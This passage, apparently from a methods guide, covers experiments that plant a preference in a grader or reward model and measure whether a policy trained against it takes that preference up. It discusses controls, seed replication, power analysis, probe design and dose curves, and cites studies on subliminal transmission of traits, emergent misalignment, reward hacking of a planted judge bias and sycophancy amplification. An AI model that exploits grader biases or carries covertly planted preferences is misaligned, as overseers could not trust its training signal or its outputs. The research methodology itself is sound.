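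Individual control runs can also differ widely from the average drift. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% on arithmetic problems. When it learned from answers that the earlier checkpoint had written, it gained 4.5 points on average, but the best of the 16 runs finished at 80%. A researcher who trained only that run would have reported a 66.5-point gain from random rewards.

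A neutral run also has to use the same prompts as the planted run, including the instructions around the question. In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no evaluation exceeded 23%.

These are capability scores, which probably respond to random rewards differently from a preference about savings accounts. But shared drift is large for preferences as well. In Kim and Choi's experiments with judges that favor an animal, the standard deviation of the drift shared by both runs of a pair was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal they were looking for. In most cases, both policies moved in the same direction and differed only in how far.

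A random-reward run can also help explain the 8-point drift in the neutral run. If the invented adviser also ended at 38% under random scores, training itself would be the likely cause. If it stayed at 30%, the drift would more likely come from something the unmodified judge rewards.

### Swapping the labels

In DPO, the grader affects the policy only by choosing the winner in each pair of answers, so experimenters can run a control that takes fewer resources by keeping every pair and swapping the winner and the loser. Any effect of training on those texts that doesn't depend on which one wins should appear in both the original and swapped runs.

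Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, relied on this control to test whether labels alone can carry a preference. Their policy was Qwen 2.5 7B with no preference added. It received prompts asking it to continue a short list of numbers, and wrote five continuations of each. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats (or lions, or pandas). For each continuation they computed

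score = log p(continuation | loves cats) − log p(continuation | neutral prompt)

and took the highest-scoring continuation as the winner and the lowest as the loser. The policy then trained on these pairs, either by DPO or by ordinary fine-tuning on the winners alone. In the swapped arm it trained on the same pairs in reverse. A control policy learned from labels that a judge with no favourite animal had chosen.

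Each policy was asked 50 variants of one multiple-choice question about its favourite animal, with the three target animals and two others as options. The result was the average probability it gave to the target. The DPO results below include a second round, in which each trained policy wrote new continuations for the judge to label.

| Animal | Round | Normal minus control | Swapped minus control | Normal minus swapped |
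|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Cat | 2 | +5.94 | −2.30 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 1 | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Lion | 2 | +5.46 | −4.12 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1 | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |
| Panda | 2 | −0.19 | −0.37 | 0.18 |

For cats and lions, normal labels raised the preference and swapped labels lowered it, as one would expect if the labels carried it. The effect for pandas was small in the first round and had almost vanished by the second. Half the difference between the normal and swapped arms is almost the same for lions and cats, at 6.6 and 6.7. Judged against the control alone, the lion preference seems to have transferred much better than the cat preference (9.51 against 5.47), but that gap comes from a shift that the normal and swapped arms share, which was upward for lions and downward for cats.

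Part of that shift may come from the control itself. With no favourite animal, the two terms of the score cancel, so Magistrali and colleagues ranked the control's continuations by plain likelihood instead. The control policy thus learned to prefer typical number sequences, while the other two policies learned from labels that mostly ignored how typical a sequence was. The control therefore differs from the other arms in its scoring rule as well as in having no preference. Comparing normal with swapped labels avoids this problem.

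The paper's summary states that the transmitted traits strengthen over repeated rounds of training. This was true of fine-tuning on the winners, where the total difference grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions and from 1.35 to 1.92 for pandas. With DPO, the difference shrank for all three animals, although for cats and lions it was still larger than with fine-tuning.

The most instructive result came from a method that failed. Most real judges give a verdict in text, so Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that read two continuations and named the one that better reflected its inner preferences. They asked it twice, reversing the order the second time, to cancel any preference for a position. After DPO on the cat-loving judge's verdicts, the normal policy gave cats a higher probability than the control did on 82% of the questions. But the swapped policy, trained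 on the opposite of every verdict, gave cats a higher probability than both the control and the normal policy did on every question, so the 82% result is not clear evidence of transfer.

The direction of the labels can't have raised the preference for cats. Running DPO on those texts may have favoured cats whichever way the labels pointed, or the control may have drifted away from the texts. The normal arm also scored below the control for lions (72% against 100%) and pandas (54% against 66%). When the judge was instead a model that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning, the normal arm came out ahead for lions and pandas but still not for cats.

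Swapping the labels works well here because no number sequence is better than another. In the finance experiment, the judge's labels reflect both caution and good advice, so reversing them would train the policy to give bolder and worse advice. The inverted reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reverses quality, since it rewards wrong answers and not right ones. A judge with the opposite preference reverses only the preference and still rewards quality, so it is the better control whenever quality matters.

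### Removing a preference instead of adding one

The same logic works in reverse, with a grader that already has a bias. The paired GRPO runs in *BiasReducer* take a reward model as it is and compare it with a copy whose final scoring layer the researchers have edited. If w holds the weights of that layer and C is the direction in the reward model's internal representation that varies with an attribute such as length, the edited weights are

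w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

At λ = 1, the score is no longer linearly correlated with the measured attribute. The researchers chose λ separately for each attribute and combined up to four edits, keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within two points.

One experiment trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 80 rounds against each version of a reward model, the original and an edited one. A separate language model then judged answers to 100 new prompts. After training with the original reward model, 74% of Qwen's answers and 70% of Llama's were needlessly wordy, compared with 58% and 55% with the edited one. The edit made a difference of 16 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, so the two policies seem to have been about equally susceptible to the reward model's preference for long answers. Without the edited reward model as a control, Llama would have appeared to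 hardly acquire the preference, because its share started at 66%, while Qwen's started at 53%. This gap seems to come from how the rest of the training affected each policy.

The edited reward model is not quite neutral, because the search allowed λ values up to 2, and any value above 1 makes the model slightly penalize the attribute. Llama's answers ended up less wordy than before training, which could be due to ordinary drift or to such a penalty. Telling these apart would take a third run, with a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes length. The results also don't include a measure of variation between repeated training runs. Without one, the sycophancy differences of four answers in 100 for Qwen and eight for Llama are weak evidence.

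### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Controls remove systematic causes, but two runs with the same grader and different random seeds will still produce different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this while fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The researchers trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of added weights they trained. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than every difference between single runs that they had measured in the project, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

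Asking more questions would have helped little. The choice of questions gave a test of that size a margin of error of about 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Suppose the invented adviser's caution varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 1,000 independent questions, the error from the questions is at most 1.6 points, and the total error is √(8² + 1.6²), or about 8.2. Using 100,000 questions only reduces the total to 8.0, while averaging ten runs of 1,000 questions each reduces it to 2.6.

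In the text-verdict experiment with cats, Magistrali and colleagues counted questions rather than training runs. They give their 82% an error of 5.4 points, which is what 50 independent questions would produce (√(0.82 × 0.18/50)). The same formula gives the swapped arm's 100% an error of zero, which cannot be a sensible estimate of how much a second training run might differ. The 50 questions are also reworded versions of one question, so they provide fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence even about the one policy that answered them.

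Good methods exist for the within-policy part of the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models question by question and for handling questions that come in related groups. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of most questions and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, to measure how much apparent change is noise. The equivalent check in a planting experiment would be to train two policies against the same judge with different seeds and analyze them as if their judges had differed. If the analysis often finds "uptake" between them, it is faulty.

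Many published results rest on one run per condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a single seed for each of 104 combinations of model and training data, and acknowledges that its error bars leave out variation between training runs. That variation can change a qualitative conclusion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect consistently across seeds.

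Some measures vary more from seed to seed than others. In the Greek experiment, the length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words in all three seeds, while the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Experimenters therefore need to estimate the spread for their own probe.

The grader may need replicating as well. Experimenters who fine-tune one cautious judge and train 20 policies against it learn much more about that judge than about what planting caution usually does. Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight judges for each preference, differing only in seed, and found that even the direction in which a judge pushed the policy could vary with the seed. Another reason to start with a fixed bonus is that it has no seed of its own.

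### Calculating the number of seed pairs

A seed pair makes some of this noise cancel. The two runs share their starting weights, prompts and seed, and only their graders differ. If s is the standard deviation of the difference across pairs and Δ is the true difference, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / Δ²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists). For a 5-point effect and an 8-point spread between pairs, the formula gives 2.8² × 64/25, or about 20 pairs and 40 training runs. Accounting for the fact that the spread is estimated from the same data raises this to about 22 pairs.

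The required number grows with the square of s/Δ, so a 2.5-point effect would need about 80 pairs. For unpaired runs, s² becomes 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same grader. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this version with a σ of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per condition, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99. Verma warns that the variation in a score between checkpoints of one run, or between samples of questions, can't be used to work out how many runs are needed.

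The more strongly the results of the two runs in a pair are correlated, the fewer pairs are needed. If σ is the standard deviation across single runs and ρ is the correlation within pairs, the standard deviation s of the paired differences is given by s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). When σ is 5.7 points, s is 8 points if ρ is 0 and 5.7 points if ρ is 0.5, which cuts the requirement from 20 pairs to 10. The correlation may not be high, because the two policies start writing different answers soon after the first update.

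Pairing runs with opposite preferences reduces the number needed further. If a preference for boldness has an effect equal and opposite to that of the planted preference, the two runs differ by 10 points instead of 5. With the same 8-point spread, the formula gives 5 pairs, or 7 or 8 after allowing for the small sample. The symmetry is an assumption, so a reasonable plan might use most of the runs for planted and opposite pairs and add some neutral runs to check it.

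The experimenters could also reduce the noise. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between runs, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. But changing the training set-up may also change how readily the policy takes up a preference.

All of this requires an estimate of s, and a small pilot gives a poor one. The researchers estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three Greek runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Since the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the upper limit implies about 145 times as many runs as the lower one. It's safer to plan for a standard deviation somewhat larger than the pilot's estimate.

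Kim and Choi used a sign-flip test, which suits small experiments. If the preference made no difference, either run of a pair would have been equally likely to come out ahead, so each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test computes the average difference for every combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, which occurs when all five differences have the same sign. With six pairs it is 0.03. An experiment with fewer than six pairs can't reach the 5% level, even with an effect as large as the finance adviser's.

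### Correcting for many comparisons

A planting experiment usually measures more than one outcome. If the experimenters test 46 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the planted preference affects none of them, they should expect two or three "significant" results, and the chance of at least one is 91%. Reporting the best of several checkpoints also raises the chance of a false positive.

The simplest protection against false findings is to name one main outcome before training, such as the share of cautious answers on new finance questions after a fixed number of steps. For the other outcomes, a common choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than (its rank/m) × 5%, and accepts that result and all those before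 it. With 46 tests, a single finding would need a p-value of about 0.001 or less, but if ten were accepted together, the largest of their p-values could be as high as about 0.011.

Kim and Choi ran 46 usable versions of their paired experiment, with different models, animals and kinds of text. In one-sided tests, 24 were significant at the 5% level, and 17 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons at a 5% false-discovery rate. The correction matters most for isolated results. Among twelve versions in which they sampled the policy's answers, one had a one-sided p-value of 0.012, which looks convincing by itself, but accepting it after correction would mean tolerating a false-discovery rate of 28%.

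### When no effect appears

For the other versions, Kim and Choi report that they did not detect an effect with the number of seed pairs they ran, not that there was no effect. Two of their null results show why this distinction matters. In one, 16 pairs gave an estimated shift of 0.0007, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.005. The smallest shift they established anywhere was 0.011, so this version probably had no effect of a comparable size. In the other, 8 pairs gave an estimate of 0.030, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.097. That interval contains both zero and the largest shift in the study, 0.082, so the experiment wasn't precise enough to settle the question.

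A null result is therefore informative only when reported with its confidence interval. Suppose the finance experimenters train 20 pairs with the 8-point spread and find an average difference of 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to 4.7. They can reasonably rule out an uptake of 5 points, but not one of 4. They would need more than 60 pairs to narrow the interval to 2 points either side of the average.

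To claim that a preference did not transfer, researchers should decide in advance what range of uptake is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls inside it. Kaplan builds such bounds into the method, so a finding of "no change" is reported with the size of change that could have gone undetected. Kaplan also creates models with a known amount of drift to confirm that the questions can detect it. For the finance adviser, this check could use a single pair trained with a very large bonus for caution. If the probes miss that effect as well, the problem may be in the probes or the training, and the null result is little evidence about the preference.

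## Writing held-out probes and measuring uptake

The experimenters asked both policies the same new questions and counted the cautious answers, which made up 58% of the planted policy's answers and 38% of the neutral policy's. The questions they chose and how they counted can distort this comparison, even when the training runs are well controlled.

### Separating the probes from the training material

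A planting experiment uses up to three sets of questions: those that teach the grader its preference, those the policy trains on, and the probes. Overlap between any two sets causes a different problem. A grader that learned to prefer caution from a question about paying off a car loan may favour caution more strongly on that question than on new ones, so a policy that trains on the same question gets an unusually strong signal. If the policy trains on a question that is also a probe, its cautious answer may be memorised. And a probe copied from the grader's training examples tests the policy where the preference is probably strongest.

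Randomly assigned sets can still overlap, because two rewordings of one question can land in different sets. *Behavioral Canaries* split its source documents before building examples from them. For the finance adviser, the equivalent is to split by situation, so that every question about car loans goes into the same set.

Probes that share a format with the training questions can also inflate the score. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be cautious with their own resources by teaching them a written description of that character. Their main test offered menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, so they kept such menus out of the training questions. For comparison, they trained other models directly on the menu format. When asked instead to divide a budget freely, these comparison models often answered in their training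 template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Across four kinds of altered test, the comparison models built on Qwen made the intended choice 46–57% of the time, while the best character-trained versions did so 90% and 95% of the time. With Gemma, the comparison models did as well or better, so a shared format doesn't always inflate the score, but only a test in a different format can show whether it has.

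Experimenters also need separate questions for decisions they make during the experiment, such as which checkpoint to use. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned "teacher" models to prefer an animal, then trained "student" models on number sequences that the teachers wrote. They used 50 sentence openings to train the teachers, another 50 to choose among the teachers, and a third set of 50 only to score the students.

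### Counting the cases where the behaviour could occur

The most direct measure of uptake is how often the policy shows the preference, out of the probes that give it the chance to. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 finance probes offer a real choice between a cautious and a bold option, and the policy chooses the cautious one in 348 of those 600. The rate is 58%. Dividing by all 1,000 probes would give about 35% and understate uptake.

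The safest approach is to decide which questions count before training, from the questions alone, because training can change which answers qualify. Suppose 1,000 answers from the untrained adviser include 300 cautious ones, 500 bold ones and 200 that tell the reader to consult a professional, and after training the counts are 300, 300 and 400. Cautious answers are still 30% of the total, but their share of the answers that make a recommendation has risen from 37.5% to 50%. A reader needs both percentages to see that the adviser has become less bold without giving cautious answers more often.

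Kim and Choi faced a similar problem with their animal-loving judges, so they counted an animal as chosen only if its name was the first word of the answer. In one version of the experiment, training changed the order in which the policy mentioned two animals but not which one it chose in these direct answers. Counting every mention would have produced a false effect.

### Forced choices and the order of the options

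Forced-choice questions have a clear denominator, and their answers can be scored without a model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such questions for 28 tendencies, including risk aversion. Each question has one option that expresses the tendency more strongly, one that expresses it less, and a distractor that is wrong for an unrelated reason. The distractor helps distinguish a policy that training has confused from one that has just become more cautious, because only the confused policy should pick it more often.

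The questions also vary in how strong a tendency they are meant to detect, on a scale from −3 to +3. If the policy already takes the cautious option in every easy case, the harder cases can still show an increase in caution. The intended strengths are only approximate. When a second language model judged 8,374 questions without seeing the intended range, its range matched exactly for 30.5% of them, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. It would help to try the questions on the untrained policy first.

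The main weakness of forced choice is its sensitivity to the order of the options. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, training produced this sensitivity, which could look like a preference about content. Kim and Choi found that the apparent preference often reversed when they swapped the order of two animals, so they did not use forced choice to compare seed pairs in their main experiments.

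The usual remedy for position bias is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. If the adviser picks the cautious option 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%. However, a policy that always picks the first option will average 50%, whatever it would otherwise prefer. Averaging would then hide any uptake, so the two orders are worth reporting separately.

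### Open answers and the model that scores them

Open questions are closer to what users ask, but someone has to classify the answers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) avoided classifying answers where they could. They measured a preference for cats by asking for a favourite animal in one word and counting the answers that named cats. To test whether a model had started to talk like a pirate, they asked open questions and had a language model compare its answers with the original model's.

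That scoring model was told which answer came from the trained model, and its list of telltale words included ordinary ones such as "ship" and "sail". Neither problem is likely to matter much when the answers begin "Aye matey", but financial caution is subtler, so the scoring model for it should not be told which policy wrote the answer.

The scoring model may also share the planted preference, so the cautious judge can't be reused for scoring. Even an unmodified model from the same family may have some of the same leanings. *BiasReducer* used a separate evaluation model that was not involved in training. It rated quality with one prompt and unwanted attributes with another, and the quality prompt included an instruction not to reward superficial style. Without this separation, a model that favors cautious answers might also rate them higher for quality.

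Classification errors do the most harm when they differ between the planted and control runs. Suppose both policies are cautious in 38% of answers, and the classifier recognises 90% of cautious answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The measured rate for the control is then 40.4%. If the planted policy has picked up a careful tone that leads the classifier to wrongly flag 25% of its other answers, its measured rate is 49.7%. The 9.3-point difference looks like uptake but comes entirely from classification error. To catch this, people can label a sample of answers from every run without knowing which run each answer came from.

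### Log-probability margins

Experimenters with access to the policy's probabilities can detect much smaller changes. Kim and Choi used 40 partly written answers that stopped just before the name of an animal, and computed

B = average of [log p(first animal) − log p(second animal)]

for each policy. Their measure of transfer, S, is half the difference between the changes in B in the two runs of a seed pair. An S of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07, between the two policies. Starting from an even split, that would change the choice by less than two percentage points, and detecting it by sampling would take roughly 13,000 answers from each policy.

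The units are hard to compare across experiments. The starting values of B differed by a factor of about 100 between pairs of animals, and the same update moved the Llama policy's margin about 2.5 times as far as the Qwen policy's. A margin also covers only the wording the experimenters chose to score, and it can move without changing the answers users see.

Some probes stop working during training. In another test, Kim and Choi measured how likely each of two animal names was to begin the answer to an open question. Training on lists of numbers or invented words often made both names much less likely. They discarded this test wherever the average log-probability of the two names had fallen by more than 0.45, which removed it from 25 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment.

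Percentages can also hide differences between models when scores are close to 100%. Of 102 teachers that Tang and colleagues trained to prefer dogs, 60 gave "dog" a probability above 99% on the questions used to choose among them. The students of those 60 teachers gave "dog" probabilities ranging from 3.6% to 96.8%. Among these 60, teachers with higher scores tended to have students with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.51), so the teachers did differ, although their percentages were almost identical. Log-odds spread such scores out, with 99% at 4.6 and 99.9% at 6.9.

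### Checking whether a word has become likelier everywhere

A policy may answer "dog" more often when asked about its favourite animal only because it has become more likely to output the word in any context. To check for this, Tang and colleagues wrote 20 sentence openings after which an animal would be out of place, such as "Two plus two is" and "The capital of France is". They measured the probability that the next word was the target animal, and compared each student with a control student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

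On questions about favourite animals, the target's probability rose by 0.29 to 0.47, depending on the animal. The combined probability of nine other animals fell by 0.01 to 0.02, so the students had not just become more likely to name animals in general. On the unrelated openings, the target's probability rose by only 0.018.

A rise of 0.018 is small beside 0.29, but it may not be small relative to the starting probability. If "dog" had a 1 in 10,000 chance of following "Two plus two is" before training, that rise would make it about 180 times as likely, whereas a rise from 0.01 to 0.40 on a preference question would make the preferred answer only 40 times as likely. Comparing log-probabilities could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing probabilities, so readers need the starting values to judge the result.

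For the finance adviser, the unrelated prompts might ask for a bread recipe or the boiling point of water, and the experimenters would count mentions of savings accounts and prudence. Questions about mountain hikes or surgery are different because the model could reasonably advise caution, so a rise in cautious answers might be evidence of a wider disposition.

The experimenters should also check whether training has damaged the policy. Tang and colleagues tracked how well their students predicted ordinary text. Longer training could strengthen the transferred preference, but it also made the students worse at predicting text. The control students got worse to a similar degree without acquiring the preference, so the damage alone did not cause the preference.

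### Four probes for the finance adviser

The first probe is a forced choice: "A reader with a secure job and six months of expenses saved receives $5,000. Should they pay off part of a loan at 5% interest, invest in a broad share fund for ten years, or leave the money in an account that pays nothing and charges a monthly fee?" The first two options are both defensible, and the third is the distractor. Asking the question with the options in all six orders would show whether the policy tends towards caution when the prompt lists the options.

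An open question would test whether the policy recommends caution when the prompt doesn't name a cautious option: "My grandmother left me $20,000. I rent, I have no debts, and I might buy a flat one day. What should I do with it?" If the first probe shows uptake and this one doesn't, the policy may have learned to pick cautious-looking options from a list without changing its ordinary advice.

Another probe would check for excessive caution: "I can have $5 now or a 75% chance of $600. Which should I take?" Dhoot and colleagues used this choice to illustrate the difference between reasonable risk aversion and a reflexive preference for certainty. Their target agent values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x), which makes the gamble worth about $138 to it. The same agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it would take a certain $40 over the flip. An adviser that recommends the certain sum in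 both cases may have learned to favour certainty regardless of the odds and amounts. One of their trained models, built on Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every question where the target agent would be nearly indifferent.

The last probe compares the log-probabilities the policy assigns to "bonds" and "shares" after the opening "With the money left over each month, I suggest you buy". This could reveal a shift too small to appear in sampled answers. The experimenters should also score each word separately on the unrelated prompts, because a general rise in the probability of both words would leave the margin between them unchanged.

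### A complete design: *Behavioral Canaries*

*Behavioral Canaries* combines separate data, paired probes and many training runs. The Google researchers wanted to know whether an outside auditor could tell if a company had trained a model on documents its users supplied. They planted a conditional preference. When a document contained a certain marker, the grader favoured answers with an odd string near the beginning, such as a run of random capital letters.

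The researchers put this pattern into 1% of the training examples by adding the marker to the document, an instruction to the question and the string to the answer. Simulated feedback normally accepted better answers 60% of the time and worse ones 40% of the time. When the document had the marker, they raised the chance of acceptance by up to 10 percentage points if the answer contained the string and lowered it if not. They removed such strings before assessing quality, and kept the average reward roughly equal for marked and unmarked documents.

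Each trial divided the documents into three non-overlapping sets, one each for the reward model, the policy and the audit. Half of the trials included the documents in training. The other half, the controls, left them out, so their reward models and policies could not connect the string with the marker.

For every audit document, the researchers prepared a clean version and a marked version with the same question. They then measured how likely the policy was to write the string m at a fixed point in the answer:

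s = average of [log p(m | marked document) − log p(m | clean document)]

Both probabilities are conditional on the same question and the same opening words of the answer. If training made the string more likely everywhere, that change would cancel out. Scoring probabilities also avoids waiting for the policy to write a string it may almost never produce.

The researchers trained 100 policies on each of two datasets, with new document splits and seeds each time, and treated each policy as one observation. The score was about 0.08 for question answering and 0.12 for meeting summaries, meaning the marker made the string about 8% and 13% more likely in relative terms, too small a change for anyone to notice by reading the answers.

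The AUROC measures how well the score separated the two kinds of policy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen policy trained with the documents scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.756 for question answering and 0.762 for summaries. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of controls, the audit detected 67% (question answering) and 60% (summaries) of the policies trained with the documents.

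The 67% is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 33% to 77%. It is also unclear how many policies it is based on. The main text gives 50 of each kind, but an appendix reports the same results with 30 of each, and 67% matches 20 out of 30 but no whole number out of 50. The detection rate stayed about the same when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives. Some policies apparently took up the preference strongly while others were indistinguishable from controls, so the average score may describe few of them well.

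Half the policies had trained with documents, but access to documents, regardless of their content, does not seem to explain why the policies differed. When the researchers repeated the comparison without any planted examples, the scores centred on zero and the AUROC was close to 0.5.

### What the 17–23% ratio measures

In *Behavioral Canaries*, the policies' scores are 17% and 23% of the reward models' gaps of 0.48 and 0.53 points. The paper interprets these percentages as the share of the reward model's bias that reaches the policy, and describes reinforcement learning as a lossy channel.

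This interpretation is unjustified because the numerator is a difference in log-probability and the denominator is a difference in reward, and there is no reason to expect one point of reward to become one unit of log-probability. GRPO standardises scores, so doubling them all would produce the same policy but halve the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the KL penalty coefficient, β. At the optimum of the training objective, a reward gap of b changes the log-odds by b/β. The study used a β of 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. If the raw scores entered the objective directly, a gap of 0.48 would change the log-odds by about 48 for PPO and 12 for GRPO, giving ratios of 10,000% and 2,500%. The ratio is therefore not the share of the preference that transferred, and a ratio of 17% does not mean that 83% was lost. The policies may have stopped far short of the optimum because training was brief,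 or because they wrote the string too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. It is safer to conclude that the preference was much easier to detect in the reward model than in the policy.

A comparable ratio requires the same measurement for the reward model and the policy. *Alignment Tampering* provides one only for the reward model. The researchers built counterfactual pairs, with and without the keyword "AI", for 1,000 prompts held out from reward model training. One reward model preferred the keyword version in 96.8% of pairs. A policy could choose between the same two answers, which would put both models on one scale.

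In the finance example, planting raised the judge's preference for the cautious version from 61% to 88% of pairs, or 27 points. Suppose the neutral policy chooses the cautious version in 52% of the same pairs and the planted policy chooses it in 61%. That difference is 9 points, so the ratio of the policy's change to the judge's is 33%. In log-odds, the changes are 0.37 and 1.55 and the ratio is 24%, so the experimenters should choose the scale in advance. The ratio would also vary with the KL penalty and the length of training, so it describes one training recipe, not reinforcement learning in general.

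Alternatively, the experimenters could compare the policy with the optimum. If the judge's bonus for caution equals the KL coefficient β and the objective uses raw scores, the bonus would raise the optimal policy's log-odds of a cautious answer by 1. The planted policy's 58% and the neutral policy's 38% differ by 0.81 in log-odds, or 81% of the change at the optimum. On this measure, 100% means the bonus shifted the policy as much as it would shift the optimum, but the calculation requires a known bonus and a KL penalty. With GRPO, the experimenters would also have to record the standard deviation of the scores in each group, because GRPO standardises them.

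## Varying the strength of the preference and the length of training

All the finance runs so far used one bonus size and one length of training. If the policy had not picked up the preference, the experimenters could not have told whether the preference fails to transfer, the bonus was too small, or training was too short. To separate these cases, they can train policies with different bonus sizes and measure each one at several points during training. This also makes a positive result more convincing, because uptake that rises with the bonus is hard to explain by chance.

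### The dose curve at the optimum

With a KL penalty of strength β, a bonus of b multiplies the odds of the favoured feature by exp(b/β) at the optimum. If the feature is unrelated to quality, the rest of the reward leaves it at its base rate p, so the policy should show it in a share

p · exp(b/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(b/β))

of its answers. For three base rates this gives:

| b/β | Base rate 30% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
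|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 96% | 36% | 5.2% |

A dose of 2 makes a common habit dominant but leaves a habit with a base rate of 0.1% below 1%. Raising a habit to 50% takes a dose of 0.85 if its base rate is 30%, and 6.9 if its base rate is 0.1%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact shift for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. For a small bonus b, the shift is approximately p(1 − p) · b/β, where p is the base rate, so the curve starts out about 210 times as steep at a base rate of 30% as at 0.1%.

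Varying β while leaving the grader alone rescales every other reward along with the planted preference. Suppose the judge gives every cautious answer 0.5, gives 95% of bold answers 0, and gives the remaining 5%, which are brilliant, a score of 4. Cautious answers therefore score 0.3 points higher on average. With β at 4, the optimal policy raises the share of cautious answers from 30% to 31%. With β at 1, the share falls to 16%, because the brilliant bold answers now make up most of the output. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. Changing b at a fixed β avoids the problem, since the odds relative to the zero-bonus run still change by a factor of exp(b/β).

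An average over all questions can also hide opposite changes on different groups of questions. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 answers that agreed with a mistaken user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection with larger values of N made the model agree more often on those questions and less often on the others. The finance experimenters could sort their questions by whether the unmodified judge already favours caution, and plot a dose curve for each group.

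### Why real training departs from the curve

In practice, training runs usually stop before the policy reaches the optimum, and they can reinforce the feature only when the policy produces it. If 0.1% of answers contain the feature at the start, only about 1% of groups of ten answers will include it.

A simplified GRPO run shows how much this slows the start of training. Suppose the answers in each group differ only in whether they are cautious, and training can change only the log-odds of caution. The average push on those log-odds then equals the average standard deviation of caution within a group. For groups of ten, this is 0.42 at a base rate of 30% and 0.003 at 0.1%, or about 140 times weaker. The push grows as caution becomes more common, so uptake tends to be very slow at first and then rapid.

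The bonus doesn't appear in that calculation, because standardising removes it. It matters again once answers also differ in quality. If quality scores have a standard deviation of s within a group, the standardised bonus is approximately

b / √(s² + b² · p(1 − p))

When s is 1 and p is 30%, standardising turns a bonus of 0.5 into 0.49 and a bonus of 5 into 2.0, so a bonus ten times as large is only about four times as large after standardising. The standardised bonus can't exceed 2.18. A dose curve under GRPO should therefore flatten at high doses even when the policy still has much room to change.

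### When policies begin to exploit a planted bias

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its experimental environment, CHERRL, computes

reward = clean judge's score + α · bias signal

where the clean score runs from 0 to 1, and the bias signal is 1 if a second judge detects the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. On each dataset the researchers planted the biases about wording, tone, self-praise and layout in separate runs, with α at 0.5.

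They tracked two quantities at every training step. The reward gap is the average difference between the total reward and the clean score. These differ only by the bonus, so the gap is α times the share of answers in which the second judge detects the feature. The shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring answers (total reward of at least 0.99) in which a fixed text pattern detects the feature.

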